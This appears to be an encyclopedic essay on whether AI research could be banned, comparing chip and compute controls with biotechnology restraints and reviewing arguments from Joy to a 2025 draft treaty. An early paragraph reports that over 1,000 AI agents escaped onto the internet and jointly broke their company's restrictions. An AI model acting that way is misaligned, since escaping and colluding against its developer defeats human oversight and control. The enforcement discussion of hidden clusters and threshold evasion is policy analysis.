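# Can AI research be banned? Controlling software compared with controlling biotechnology

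## What a ban on AI research would restrict, and why biotechnology is the comparison

A ban on AI research is a legal prohibition, with no end date, on some of the work that produces artificial intelligence systems. A moratorium, or pause, ends on a set date or when a condition is met, such as the opening of a new regulator. People have argued since at least 2000 over whether governments, or scientists acting on their own, could make either work for AI. Biotechnology is the usual comparison because biologists and governments have stopped parts of it. In the 1970s, geneticists held off some gene-splicing experiments until they had agreed on safety rules at Asilomar, in California. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Many countries also forbid doctors to change a human embryo's genes in ways that its descendants would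 inherit.

Legislators took up the question in 2026. In July more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) at the company OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions. On 3 September the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cited the incident as grounds for a permanent US ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost all intellectual tasks. In Britain more than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a similar ban drafted by the MP Alex Sobel. The government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In the same weeks the heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic supported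 a coordinated slowdown, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed one. A slowdown would restrict much less than a ban, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "pacing" does not mean stopping, as ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

### Four things a ban could cover

The phrase "AI research" covers four activities that would need quite different laws. The first is testing and publishing ideas, as when a graduate student works out a better training method, tries it on a small model on a single machine and posts the paper. The second is training a large model, which takes a data centre. The third is releasing a trained model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished system, so that anyone can download them. A model released this way is called an open-weight model. The fourth is ordinary use by people and companies who had no part in building the model.

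People who call for a ban usually mean a ban on training the most capable models, often along with a rule on deployment. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar propose that nobody may "develop or deploy" superintelligent AI, and that other advanced development should pause until a new federal agency has rules in place. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), which opposes the bill, the bill's text also forbids possessing or funding the systems it covers. That would apply even to someone who only kept a copy of the weights. The sponsors' summary contains no penalty for publishing a paper.

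A ban is only one way to limit AI development. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses the broader term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and restrain it when safety requires.

What enforcers would have to do mostly depends on which activity the law targets. To stop people from testing ideas, they would have to monitor notebooks, seminars and laptops. To stop large training runs, they would only have to monitor the places with enough chips. If the law bans releasing a model's weights, they would have to prevent the first release, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

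### What AI development needs

Building a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time) requires compute, algorithms, data and skilled people. Compute is processing power, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication.

In training, a developer starts with a network of random numbers, feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, and after each batch nudges the numbers so that the network predicts the next token a little better. A common rule of thumb gives the cost:

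training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four more to work out the correction. For a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP. One H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A single H100 would therefore need about 475 years to train this model, while ten thousand would need about 17 days.

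Inference, which means running the finished model, takes far less computation than training. It requires about two operations per weight for each token the model produces. At two bytes per weight, the file in this example takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket drive, and one server with eight H100s can hold it in memory and run it. Training the model takes thousands of chips, but running it takes one server and copying it takes only a cable. Much of the disagreement over enforcement arises because some people focus on training and others on running or copying.

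A law can regulate the expensive part through a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the example above falls slightly below that. Thresholds become less effective over time because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same ability with less compute (algorithmic progress), so a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover.

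### What biotechnology needs

Biologists depend on a longer list of physical things. They need bacterial strains, cell lines or embryos, reagents such as the enzymes that cut and join DNA, and laboratories equipped to keep organisms alive and contain the dangerous ones. They also need trained staff, because a written protocol rarely includes everything an experienced technician does without thinking. Anyone who wants to apply the work to patients needs a clinic with licensed doctors, and most academic biologists need a funder, often a government.

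Regulators can restrict biotechnology through the organizations it depends on. A funding agency can attach conditions to its grants, a medical board can take away a licence, and a supplier can refuse an order. AI developers depend on fewer such organizations. Private investors pay for frontier models, and people can use the models without going through a clinic. Chips are the exception, because many developers must buy them from a few makers.

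Biotechnology, like AI, involves information that is easy to copy. A published virus genome can be copied as easily as a file of model weights, and a microbe, once made, copies itself. But a person with a genome sequence still has to do skilled laboratory work to make a live virus or microbe, whereas a person with the weights and a suitable server can have a working system the same afternoon.

### Three senses of "feasible"

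People who argue about whether a ban is feasible may mean any of three things. They may mean that legislatures would pass it and rival states would sign it. They may mean that authorities could catch and stop violators without burdening the public more than it would tolerate. Or they may mean that the ban would last through changes of government, even as the banned activity became cheaper and more useful. The United States adopted alcohol prohibition as a constitutional amendment, but enforced it poorly and repealed it after 13 years.

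Most of the news coverage in 2026 was about whether restrictions on AI research would be adopted. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. These obstacles are serious, but political will can change within months, and a lack of it is little evidence of whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre. However, a government that doubts it could catch cheats abroad has a good reason not to sign.

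### The argument since 2000

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, started the modern debate with an essay in Wired magazine, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He argued that the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century required rare materials, closely guarded information or large-scale activity. Genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines, would require none of these. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote. He added that their products could copy themselves, so one accident or one malicious person might do unlimited damage.

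Joy rejected two ways out. He argued that defensive shields against such technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves, and that leaving the Earth would abandon most people, while the danger might follow those who left. He proposed relinquishment instead, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His target was therefore ideas, the hardest of the four activities to police. The American bill of 2026 instead targets building and running particular systems.

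Joy's model was the renunciation of biological weapons. The United States had abandoned them unilaterally, reasoning that they took enormous effort to create but others could then easily copy them, so an American programme would eventually arm America's enemies. The BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then wrote the renunciation into international law. Joy acknowledged that the model would be hard to transfer. He wrote that compliance becomes harder to check as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear technology had been fairly easy to check because its military and commercial uses were reasonably separable and inspectors could measure radioactivity. The new technologies were thoroughly commercial. Verification would need something like the regime for biological weapons "on an unprecedented scale", in cyberspace as well as at physical sites, and it would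 intrude on privacy and trade secrets. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues.

Joy wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining, and that people can copy them freely. He saw this as a reason for urgency, but it is also the best reason to think that relinquishment would fail, because a ban would have nothing physical to control if knowledge alone is enough to develop a technology.

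For AI, the premise has proved only partly true. Joy expected that by 2030 industry would be making machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A personal computer then managed very roughly a billion operations a second, so a single H100 already meets his forecast. But the leading developers train their models on many thousands of these chips, so someone who knows exactly how they do it but has only one chip cannot repeat it. Joy's argument applies much better to copied weights than to frontier training.

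Replies came quickly. Max More, a futurist philosopher, pointed out in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that nuclear weapons had spread even though they are easier to detect, and he called enforced relinquishment dystopian. The more influential reply was *Promise + Peril* (2000) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy. Kurzweil accepted that the dangers were real and that some relinquishment was right, but wrote that he and Joy differed over its "granularity".

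Kurzweil supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which professionals give up particular dangerous designs and carry on with the rest. He thought giving up all technology was neither desirable nor possible. Giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was also untenable, in his view, because nanotechnology was the result of a general trend toward smaller devices, driven by many separate projects with different goals. He argued that anyone who dropped out would be ruined economically, and that a ban would drive the work underground, leaving it to "less stable, less responsible practitioners". As an example of a fine-grained limit, he offered the guideline of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building things that can replicate in a natural environment. He also suggested banning replicators that carry their own copying instructions. A device would instead have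 to fetch them from a secure central server, which could deny access.

The distinction between broad and fine-grained bans has held up better than Kurzweil's examples. Both examples concern machines that nobody could build in 2000, so nobody lost anything by giving them up. Neither is a rule for AI, although his essay raises the worry that intelligent machines might not stay friendly. His prediction about underground work depends on how much room and equipment the work needs. A small group can hide a laboratory bench, but ten thousand chips, with the power supply and cooling they require, are much harder to hide.

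The environmental writer Bill McKibben took the other side in his 2003 book *Enough*. His main subject was human genetic engineering, but he wanted AI research to stop as well. To answer the claim that nobody ever gives up a technology, he listed societies that had: China renounced ocean seafaring in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries more recently abandoned the insecticide DDT, the ozone-destroying refrigerants called CFCs, and genetically modified crops.

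Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013), in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, went through this list in an 82-page survey of what people had proposed to do about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They were unimpressed. China now has a navy, and Japan fought in the Second World War. DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, and AGI probably has none. American farmers grow genetically modified crops on a large scale. (Joy had already noted in 2000 that US regulators had approved about 50 such crops for unlimited release.)

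These objections address different questions. Those about China and Japan concern how long a ban can last, and they are weaker than they look. Japan's shoguns, who mostly restricted gun-making rather than abolishing guns, kept their policy going for over two centuries, which would be long enough for an advocate of an AI ban who wants time to make the technology safe. Such an advocate should worry more about how the policy ended, with foreign warships in Japanese harbours in the 1850s. Japan could do without modern guns only until people who had them arrived. The objection about substitutes concerns whether a ban is adopted. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs, and mostly enforced the agreement, partly because manufacturers had something else to sell. Europe's reluctance about the crops never bound farmers in Iowa, so that case shows a regional preference and hardly counts as relinquishment.

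Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that no general, multi-use technology comparable to AGI had ever been given up for good. They saw no theoretical reason to expect this to change, so they did not consider relinquishment proposals viable.

The historical half of that verdict is probably correct, but hardly anyone has seriously tried to give up a technology as general as electricity or the printing press, so the lack of successes is weak evidence that success is impossible. As worded, the verdict also leaves room for temporary restraint and for permanent bans on one specific use of a general technology, such as the BWC.

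The 2026 bill would cover more than superintelligence, though its supporters could reply that they want to keep the rest of AI. Sanders and Casar define the forbidden system as one that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", so the ban applies by definition to a general technology. The bill also covers any system that can automate AI research, and Reason points out that its sponsors have themselves described today's models as able to do that.

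## The case that software cannot be suppressed

Joy thought people should urgently give up technologies that need nothing but knowledge. Sceptics accept much of his premise but conclude that relinquishment would fail, because a government cannot confiscate an idea or recall a file. Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, made the fullest recent case for this view in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He wrote about global schemes to hold back the development of capable AI, most of them milder than a ban. A ban would be harder to enforce, so his objections should apply to it even more strongly.

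### Koonin's three constraints

Koonin's argument has three premises:

- Verification: AI development leaves no sign by which an outsider could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, so nobody could check whether a country was keeping its promises.
- Self-interest: countries keep agreements that cost them little and break those that cost them a lot, and giving up AI would cost them military strength as well as income.
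- Beneficial applications: AI already helps so many people that no government could hold it back for long, whatever treaty it had signed.

He concludes that a comprehensive scheme would fail, and would also do damage, because law-abiding countries would slow down while others carried on.

The verification and self-interest premises depend on each other, because a country may comply with a ban if it expects inspectors to catch it cheating or if it has little to gain by cheating. The premise about benefits is independent of the other two, since voters could elect a government that repealed the ban even if inspection worked perfectly. A defender of a ban therefore has to answer the point about benefits and show either that inspectors could catch cheats or that countries would have little reason to cheat.

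### Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI

Koonin ranks technologies by how easily outsiders can detect work on them, and he puts nuclear weapons at the easy end. A country that wants a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large plants can make. Satellites can photograph the plants, seismometers can detect test explosions, and air samples may contain traces of the work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, can therefore inspect buildings and count material. Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded the system for a time, but Koonin still counts it as a partial success.

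He places biological weapons in the middle. Making them requires only a sophisticated laboratory, the right expertise and some biological material, but he thinks the makers may give themselves away. If they order custom DNA, the supplier can compare the order with the sequences of known pathogens. If they test the weapon on a large scale, they need many animals or people. A government that planned to release an agent might also vaccinate its own population first, which intelligence analysts have treated as a warning sign.

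Koonin puts AI last because he finds no equivalent of these signs. He argues that a dangerous training run looks the same from outside as one for commerce, science or entertainment. He adds that AI is making biological weapons harder to control. Programs that predict protein structures, automated laboratories and large models trained on biological data reduce the expertise a weapon-maker needs. They may also help someone design a sequence that no screening database contains.

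This ranking compares different stages of work. Large trials and vaccination campaigns come late in a weapons programme, when the weapon nearly exists, whereas Koonin looks for signs of AI while developers are still building it. Early biological work can also be very hard to detect. The Soviet Union, for example, hid an enormous programme for years after it signed the BWC.

The ranking also combines the tasks of finding a site and working out what people do there. Koonin accepts that frontier training takes place in data centres, but objects that a data centre for advertising or weather modelling differs from one for language models "only in degree, not in kind". If so, an inspector could find the building and still not know what its computers were doing. But inspectors of biological sites have the same trouble, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax.

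Large AI projects are probably easier to find than biological ones because they need so many chips. Koonin's ranking is right for someone who runs a copied model on one server, but for a company that trains frontier models, AI probably belongs between nuclear and biological weapons.

A rival's progress is harder to judge. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* examines a proposal in which the United States and China would each sabotage the other's bid for AI dominance. Both would have to monitor the other to know when to strike, and the article argues that both are likely to fail. This supports Koonin, though inspectors enforcing a ban might need less information, since they would have to establish only that a forbidden run was under way, not how close it was to success.

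### Copying a model and training one

The idea that anyone could develop AI in private is older than today's models. Replying to Joy in *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis wrote that AI research "can be done in a garage". He argued that a nuclear bomb requires substantial infrastructure and relatively few technologies, whereas there are many routes to human-level AI and researchers will probably find more. Institutions no richer than colleges were already doing the research. He therefore expected even a domestic ban to be hard to enforce.

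This was a fair description of the field in 2010. Two years later, a graduate student in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom, on two gaming graphics cards in under a week. That took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 20 million times higher, and no one can reach it with home equipment. McGinnis had limited his claim to "current levels of technology", which have since changed.

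Koonin repeats the claim in stronger terms. He writes that a bedroom or a bunker can be a laboratory, and that for a determined actor "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". His evidence for the verification premise concerns several different activities:

| Koonin's observation | Activity it concerns | What it means for a ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The main methods are in the open literature | Ideas | Nobody can make researchers forget them |
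| People can copy weights in seconds and run them with no outward sign | Copying and running | Enforcers cannot take back a released model |
| A 70-billion-parameter model trained on a rented cluster looks like weather forecasting | Training | Enforcers may need the cloud company's help |
| A bedroom can be a laboratory | Running models and small experiments | It has little bearing on frontier training |

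Only the rented cluster bears on whether someone could train a large model in secret. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, by the rule of thumb for training compute. That would occupy 4,000 H100s for a month and cost about $6 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. The customer would also need a cloud company with 4,000 chips to spare, and that company would know who was paying. Satellite images may not show whether the chips are training a model or running a weather forecast, but a law could require the company to ask its customer what the job was.

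Koonin infers too quickly that because people can copy models, they can also develop new ones unseen. His argument, like Joy's, applies much better to copied weights than to frontier training.

Copying still creates two difficulties for a ban on training. Models whose weights were already public would remain in circulation, and people could keep adapting them at far less cost than training new ones. One successful violator could also undo the ban for everybody. A laboratory that secretly trained a forbidden model and published the weights would give it to anyone with a suitable server, whereas a country that secretly builds a bomb has only that bomb. Enforcers would therefore have to catch almost every large training run, which is a better argument for the sceptics than the claim that people can train models in their bedrooms.

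### Why countries would cheat

Koonin supports the self-interest premise with the example of climate policy. Governments signed agreements at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, then withdrew, revised their targets or let emissions rise, because the costs fell immediately on identifiable groups at home while the benefits were distant and shared with free riders. He thinks AI would be worse, because a country that complied while a rival cheated would lose military power as well as money. He expects democracies with open research to comply visibly, but writes that compliance would in effect be "optional" in authoritarian states with secretive programmes.

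A July essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) applies this argument to China. It argues that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat and knows that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey. McGinnis made the general point in 2010, arguing that if the United States gave up AI, "rogue nations" would have more reason to develop it. In the 2012 book *Singularity Rising*, the economist James Miller described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which two rival militaries each push ahead with dangerous AI for fear that the other will get there first.

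Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The National Institute for Public Policy also says that China favours arms control because it is behind in several critical areas. A country that is behind has a genuine reason to want a freeze, since it gains from stopping the leader even if it has to stop too. Climate policy is also an imperfect comparison, because cutting emissions requires changes from nearly every country and industry, whereas very few countries and companies train frontier models.

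The history of nuclear weapons is mixed. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. Koonin acknowledges that non-proliferation slowed their spread but says it worked only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. That is a serious condition, but it also shows that determined governments can make the punishment for cheating severe enough that countries comply even though the weapon would be useful to them.

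The self-interest premise also assumes that a country would gain by winning the race. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a ban, denies this. It says that people who expect cheating imagine leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. At those odds, a leader who cares only about the expected outcome would go ahead unless he thought extinction was more than 19 times as bad as dominance was good (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19). If building superintelligence would kill everyone, as the book argues, he has nothing to gain.

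This reply works only if governments share that belief, and one powerful government that doubts it would be enough to revive the race. Experts disagree even about whether racing is harmful. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between rivals more stable. A government persuaded by her argument would have little reason to sign an agreement.

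### People who would lose from a ban

A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses a means of mass destruction, which few of its citizens miss. Koonin says that a country that gave up AI development would also lose better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery, higher crop yields and more accurate weather forecasts. Oncologists and farmers would therefore be among the opponents of a ban, and in his view no administration could resist them indefinitely.

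James Hughes, a sociologist who took Joy's fears seriously, drew a similar lesson from arms control in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007). He wrote that completely prohibiting nuclear, biological and chemical technologies had never been politically feasible, because all of them had beneficial uses. Governments had made their limited progress by allowing peaceful work and looking for weapons. He also thought countries needed the research for defence. A ban on all work with smallpox or anthrax would prevent anyone from developing vaccines against them, and he expected a comprehensive ban on robotics to stop defensive work in the same way.

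How many people would object depends on what the law forbids. If it stops only the training of more capable general systems, an oncologist could keep using her current software but would miss later improvements. Weather forecasters and radiologists often use specialised systems that such a law need not cover. But critics of the Sanders and Casar bill read it as covering models that people already use, and in that case Koonin's coalition would form immediately. Even a narrower ban would lose support as the missed benefits accumulated, especially if patients could see that another country had them.

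Koonin wrote in June 2026 that public opposition to AI in the United States was overwhelmingly about its uses, such as in hiring and policing, and its energy demand, rather than about whether the country should stay at the frontier. Within months, politicians in Washington and London were calling for a ban on superintelligence. They are a minority and have not passed anything, but opposition to frontier development is larger than Koonin thought.

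### Enforcing a ban at home

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* replied with practical objections. It predicted that the government would not raid companies suspected of secret training, and would have to let companies and universities certify their own compliance. Officials would struggle to list the organisations that had to certify, and would rarely discover a violation unless an employee reported it.

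Listing everyone the rule applies to would be hard if it covered small models. But in 2023 only a handful of companies could train anything beyond GPT-4, and officials could have identified most of them from news reports. Brookings also worried that when the six-month pause ended, people would argue over whether to extend, lift or replace it. A ban with no end date avoids that argument, although its opponents could try to repeal it at any time.

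Brookings made a stronger point about where to draw the line when it asked who would measure the size of a model, and whether the rule would also cover research that might let developers build powerful AI with less training. Scher (2025), who favours a treaty in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, also acknowledges that inspectors would have trouble distinguishing harmless AI work from dangerous work. McGinnis had raised the problem against Joy's proposed oath, arguing that scientists who wanted to keep it could not do so reliably because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI. A compute threshold spares officials from making that prediction, but the threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

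American law adds a further obstacle. Brookings noted that no agency had clear authority to order a moratorium, though Congress could grant it. It also said the First Amendment might protect a company's right to train a model on lawfully obtained data, but called this argument untested. Mark and Scher (2025) think the amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. They say classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a government block on speech before it is published, which American courts seldom permit. They also treat limits on releasing open models as a prior restraint. The constitutional objection is therefore strongest against a ban on publishing ideas.

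In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a government would need ever greater powers to overcome such difficulties and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, a goal known as non-proliferation. They say adversaries can match the leading models within months, partly because open-weight models follow so closely. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure, but one that delays adversaries only briefly. To do better, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones, license new releases, and perhaps control where researchers may travel. It would then face the same demands with the next powerful digital technology.

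Legislators have tried to suppress information before. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the first draft of a bill by Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe a world in which the leading companies keep training models and others learn from their methods and results. A ban that also stopped the leaders would leave the followers with nobody to learn from, and the present gap of a few months does not show how fast they would advance alone. Their warning about a single breakthrough still applies to such a ban. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, controls that depend on the cost of training will suddenly fail, and a society that relied on them will have neglected its other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan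 would build resilience instead, for example by helping hospitals find flaws in their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They had already proposed resilience as the main answer to catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

### What the sceptics would still regulate

Hughes called bans on these technologies impractical, yet he wanted global agencies that could inspect laboratories and enforce their rules by sanctions or military force. For AI, he wrote, a "facility" was irrelevant, so the agencies would have to monitor the whole global information infrastructure. Agencies capable of that could also enforce a ban. His objection to a ban was therefore mainly political, since he thought countries would not give up the benefits.

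Koonin wants much less than Hughes, but he still wants some controls on AI. He thinks regulating its uses, in areas such as lending and medical diagnosis, is feasible and already under way. He would also require frontier laboratories in the United States to keep records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to show them confidentially to a government body. That body could demand changes before a problem became a crisis, much as bank examiners do. He would seek narrow international agreements against threats such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons and AI-enabled attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons.

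The narrow agreements also face the verification problem he raises. A model designed to develop pathogens runs on the same chips as any other model, and its more harmful purpose doesn't make it easier to detect. His template is the screening of DNA orders. When this screening works, it works because a customer has to ask a company for a physical product. That is a reason to look for an equivalent supplier in AI.

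Koonin's plan for domestic oversight also assumes that American officials can find the frontier laboratories and learn what they are doing. If they can, they can probably tell when a laboratory starts a forbidden training run. He warns that a laboratory could respond to strict supervision by moving abroad or publishing its weights. Publishing is the more immediate threat, because a company could do it while legislators were still debating, whereas moving requires another country with enough chips and electricity. Koonin's remaining objection to an American ban is that developers in other countries would continue, but whether they could depends largely on who controls the supply of chips.

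## The case that a ban could be enforced through chips and criminal law

People who think governments could enforce a ban start with hardware, because only a few factories make the chips used in data centres. If governments controlled those chips, they could stop large training runs without searching personal computers. They would use criminal law against anyone who tried to evade the controls.

### Early proposals to restrict hardware

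Around 2009 the computer scientist Anthony Berglas, who feared that AI would wipe out humanity, proposed that governments restrict computer hardware. He later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could restrict hardware effectively or prevent AGI in some other way.

In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), the writer Gwern Branwen identified where such a restriction could be applied. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Branwen asked whether governments could slow this doubling, and so delay the running of copied human brains on computers, but he did not argue that they should.

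Branwen's answer was to regulate chip factories. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and the number shrank as the chips became more advanced. Twenty companies could make chips with features of 130 nanometres, by then an old standard, but only five could make them at 20 or 22. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expected one planned factory to cost more than $26 billion, roughly the price of the Manhattan Project in modern money. A factory also used up to 60 megawatts of power and miles of piping for purified water, so he thought it would be difficult to build one in secret. Factories were also easy to disrupt. In December 2010 the power at a Toshiba plant dipped for less than a tenth of a second, which cut the world's output of flash memory that quarter by 7.5%.

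Branwen thought that states could exploit this weakness but terrorists could not, because guards can easily protect a factory from a small group. He also answered the objection that nobody could stop a trend that had lasted 60 years, writing that nobody had tried to stop it and that governments had subsidised it.

The industry has become more concentrated since 2012, which strengthens his argument. But controlling factories only limits the supply of new chips. A government that wanted to stop AI training today would also have to deal with the chips companies already own.

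### Thresholds in the draft agreement

The most detailed plan for using both chip controls and criminal law is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains 15 articles with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would run it day to day. The treaty has no end date, but Scher and colleagues want it to last only until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they say might take decades. This makes it closer to a very long moratorium than to a ban.

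Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit training compute, using figures that they call guesses:

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
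| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a developer could stay just under it by training a model with 8 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens (9.6 × 10^23 FLOP). The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the limit to train its V3 model in 2024, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because they wanted to leave room for algorithmic progress.

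The treaty would let people keep using the models they already have. Governments could not recall the open-weight ones, but they could prevent anyone from gathering enough chips to improve them greatly. The technical body could also permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. This partly answers Koonin's point about beneficial uses, since oncologists might still get better software.

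### Gathering the chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Companies could keep large data centres where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would update its register of clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

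The limit of 16 follows from the training thresholds. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could perform 10^22 operations, enough to require approval, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to perform 10^24, which is prohibited. These figures assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their peak speed. If 24 such clusters worked together without losing any time, they could finish a prohibited run in a month. This would be illegal because the treaty counts chips that work together as one cluster, but enforcement would depend on someone detecting it.

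Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Under their assumptions about speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a prohibited training run in 12 days, but a run a hundred times larger would take more than three years. Enforcers could therefore miss many small violations and still prevent anyone from secretly repeating the largest training runs, at least while those runs need so much compute.

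Inspectors would also have to check what each site was doing with its chips. One method is to connect the chips with cables that are fast enough for inference but too slow for training. If inspectors could not be sure enough about a site, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to control. Monitors would follow each one from the factory through packaging and assembly to a declared site, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The monitors would rely on several chokepoints, which are inputs that few suppliers control. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory they use. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on a chip. China has begun to develop its own supply chain,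 as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, but its government would be one of the treaty's two leaders.

Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is a diplomatic problem because many states do not recognise it. It has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

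The treaty controls chip-making machines more strictly than chips. Members could normally trade chips with each other, but the United States and China would both have to approve any sale of the machines. AI chips last only a few years, but a country that joined, built a factory and then left could keep making them for much longer. The Executive Council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year, to keep members from stockpiling them before leaving.

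### Why the chip rule needs a research ban

Algorithmic progress would gradually make chip controls useless. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep unmonitored clusters from becoming more dangerous, governments would have to lower the limit of 16 H100s at the same rate, reaching a single H100 in about two and a half years. After that, they would have to consider regulating home computers.

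Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump might come with little warning. Researchers might also succeed with a quite different approach to AI that hardly needs specialised chips.

The treaty would therefore restrict research into four things:

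- better ways of training general-purpose AI
- training across scattered sites, or in ways designed to evade the thresholds
- more advanced manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The technical body would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which is banned. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. Research on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general AI abilities.

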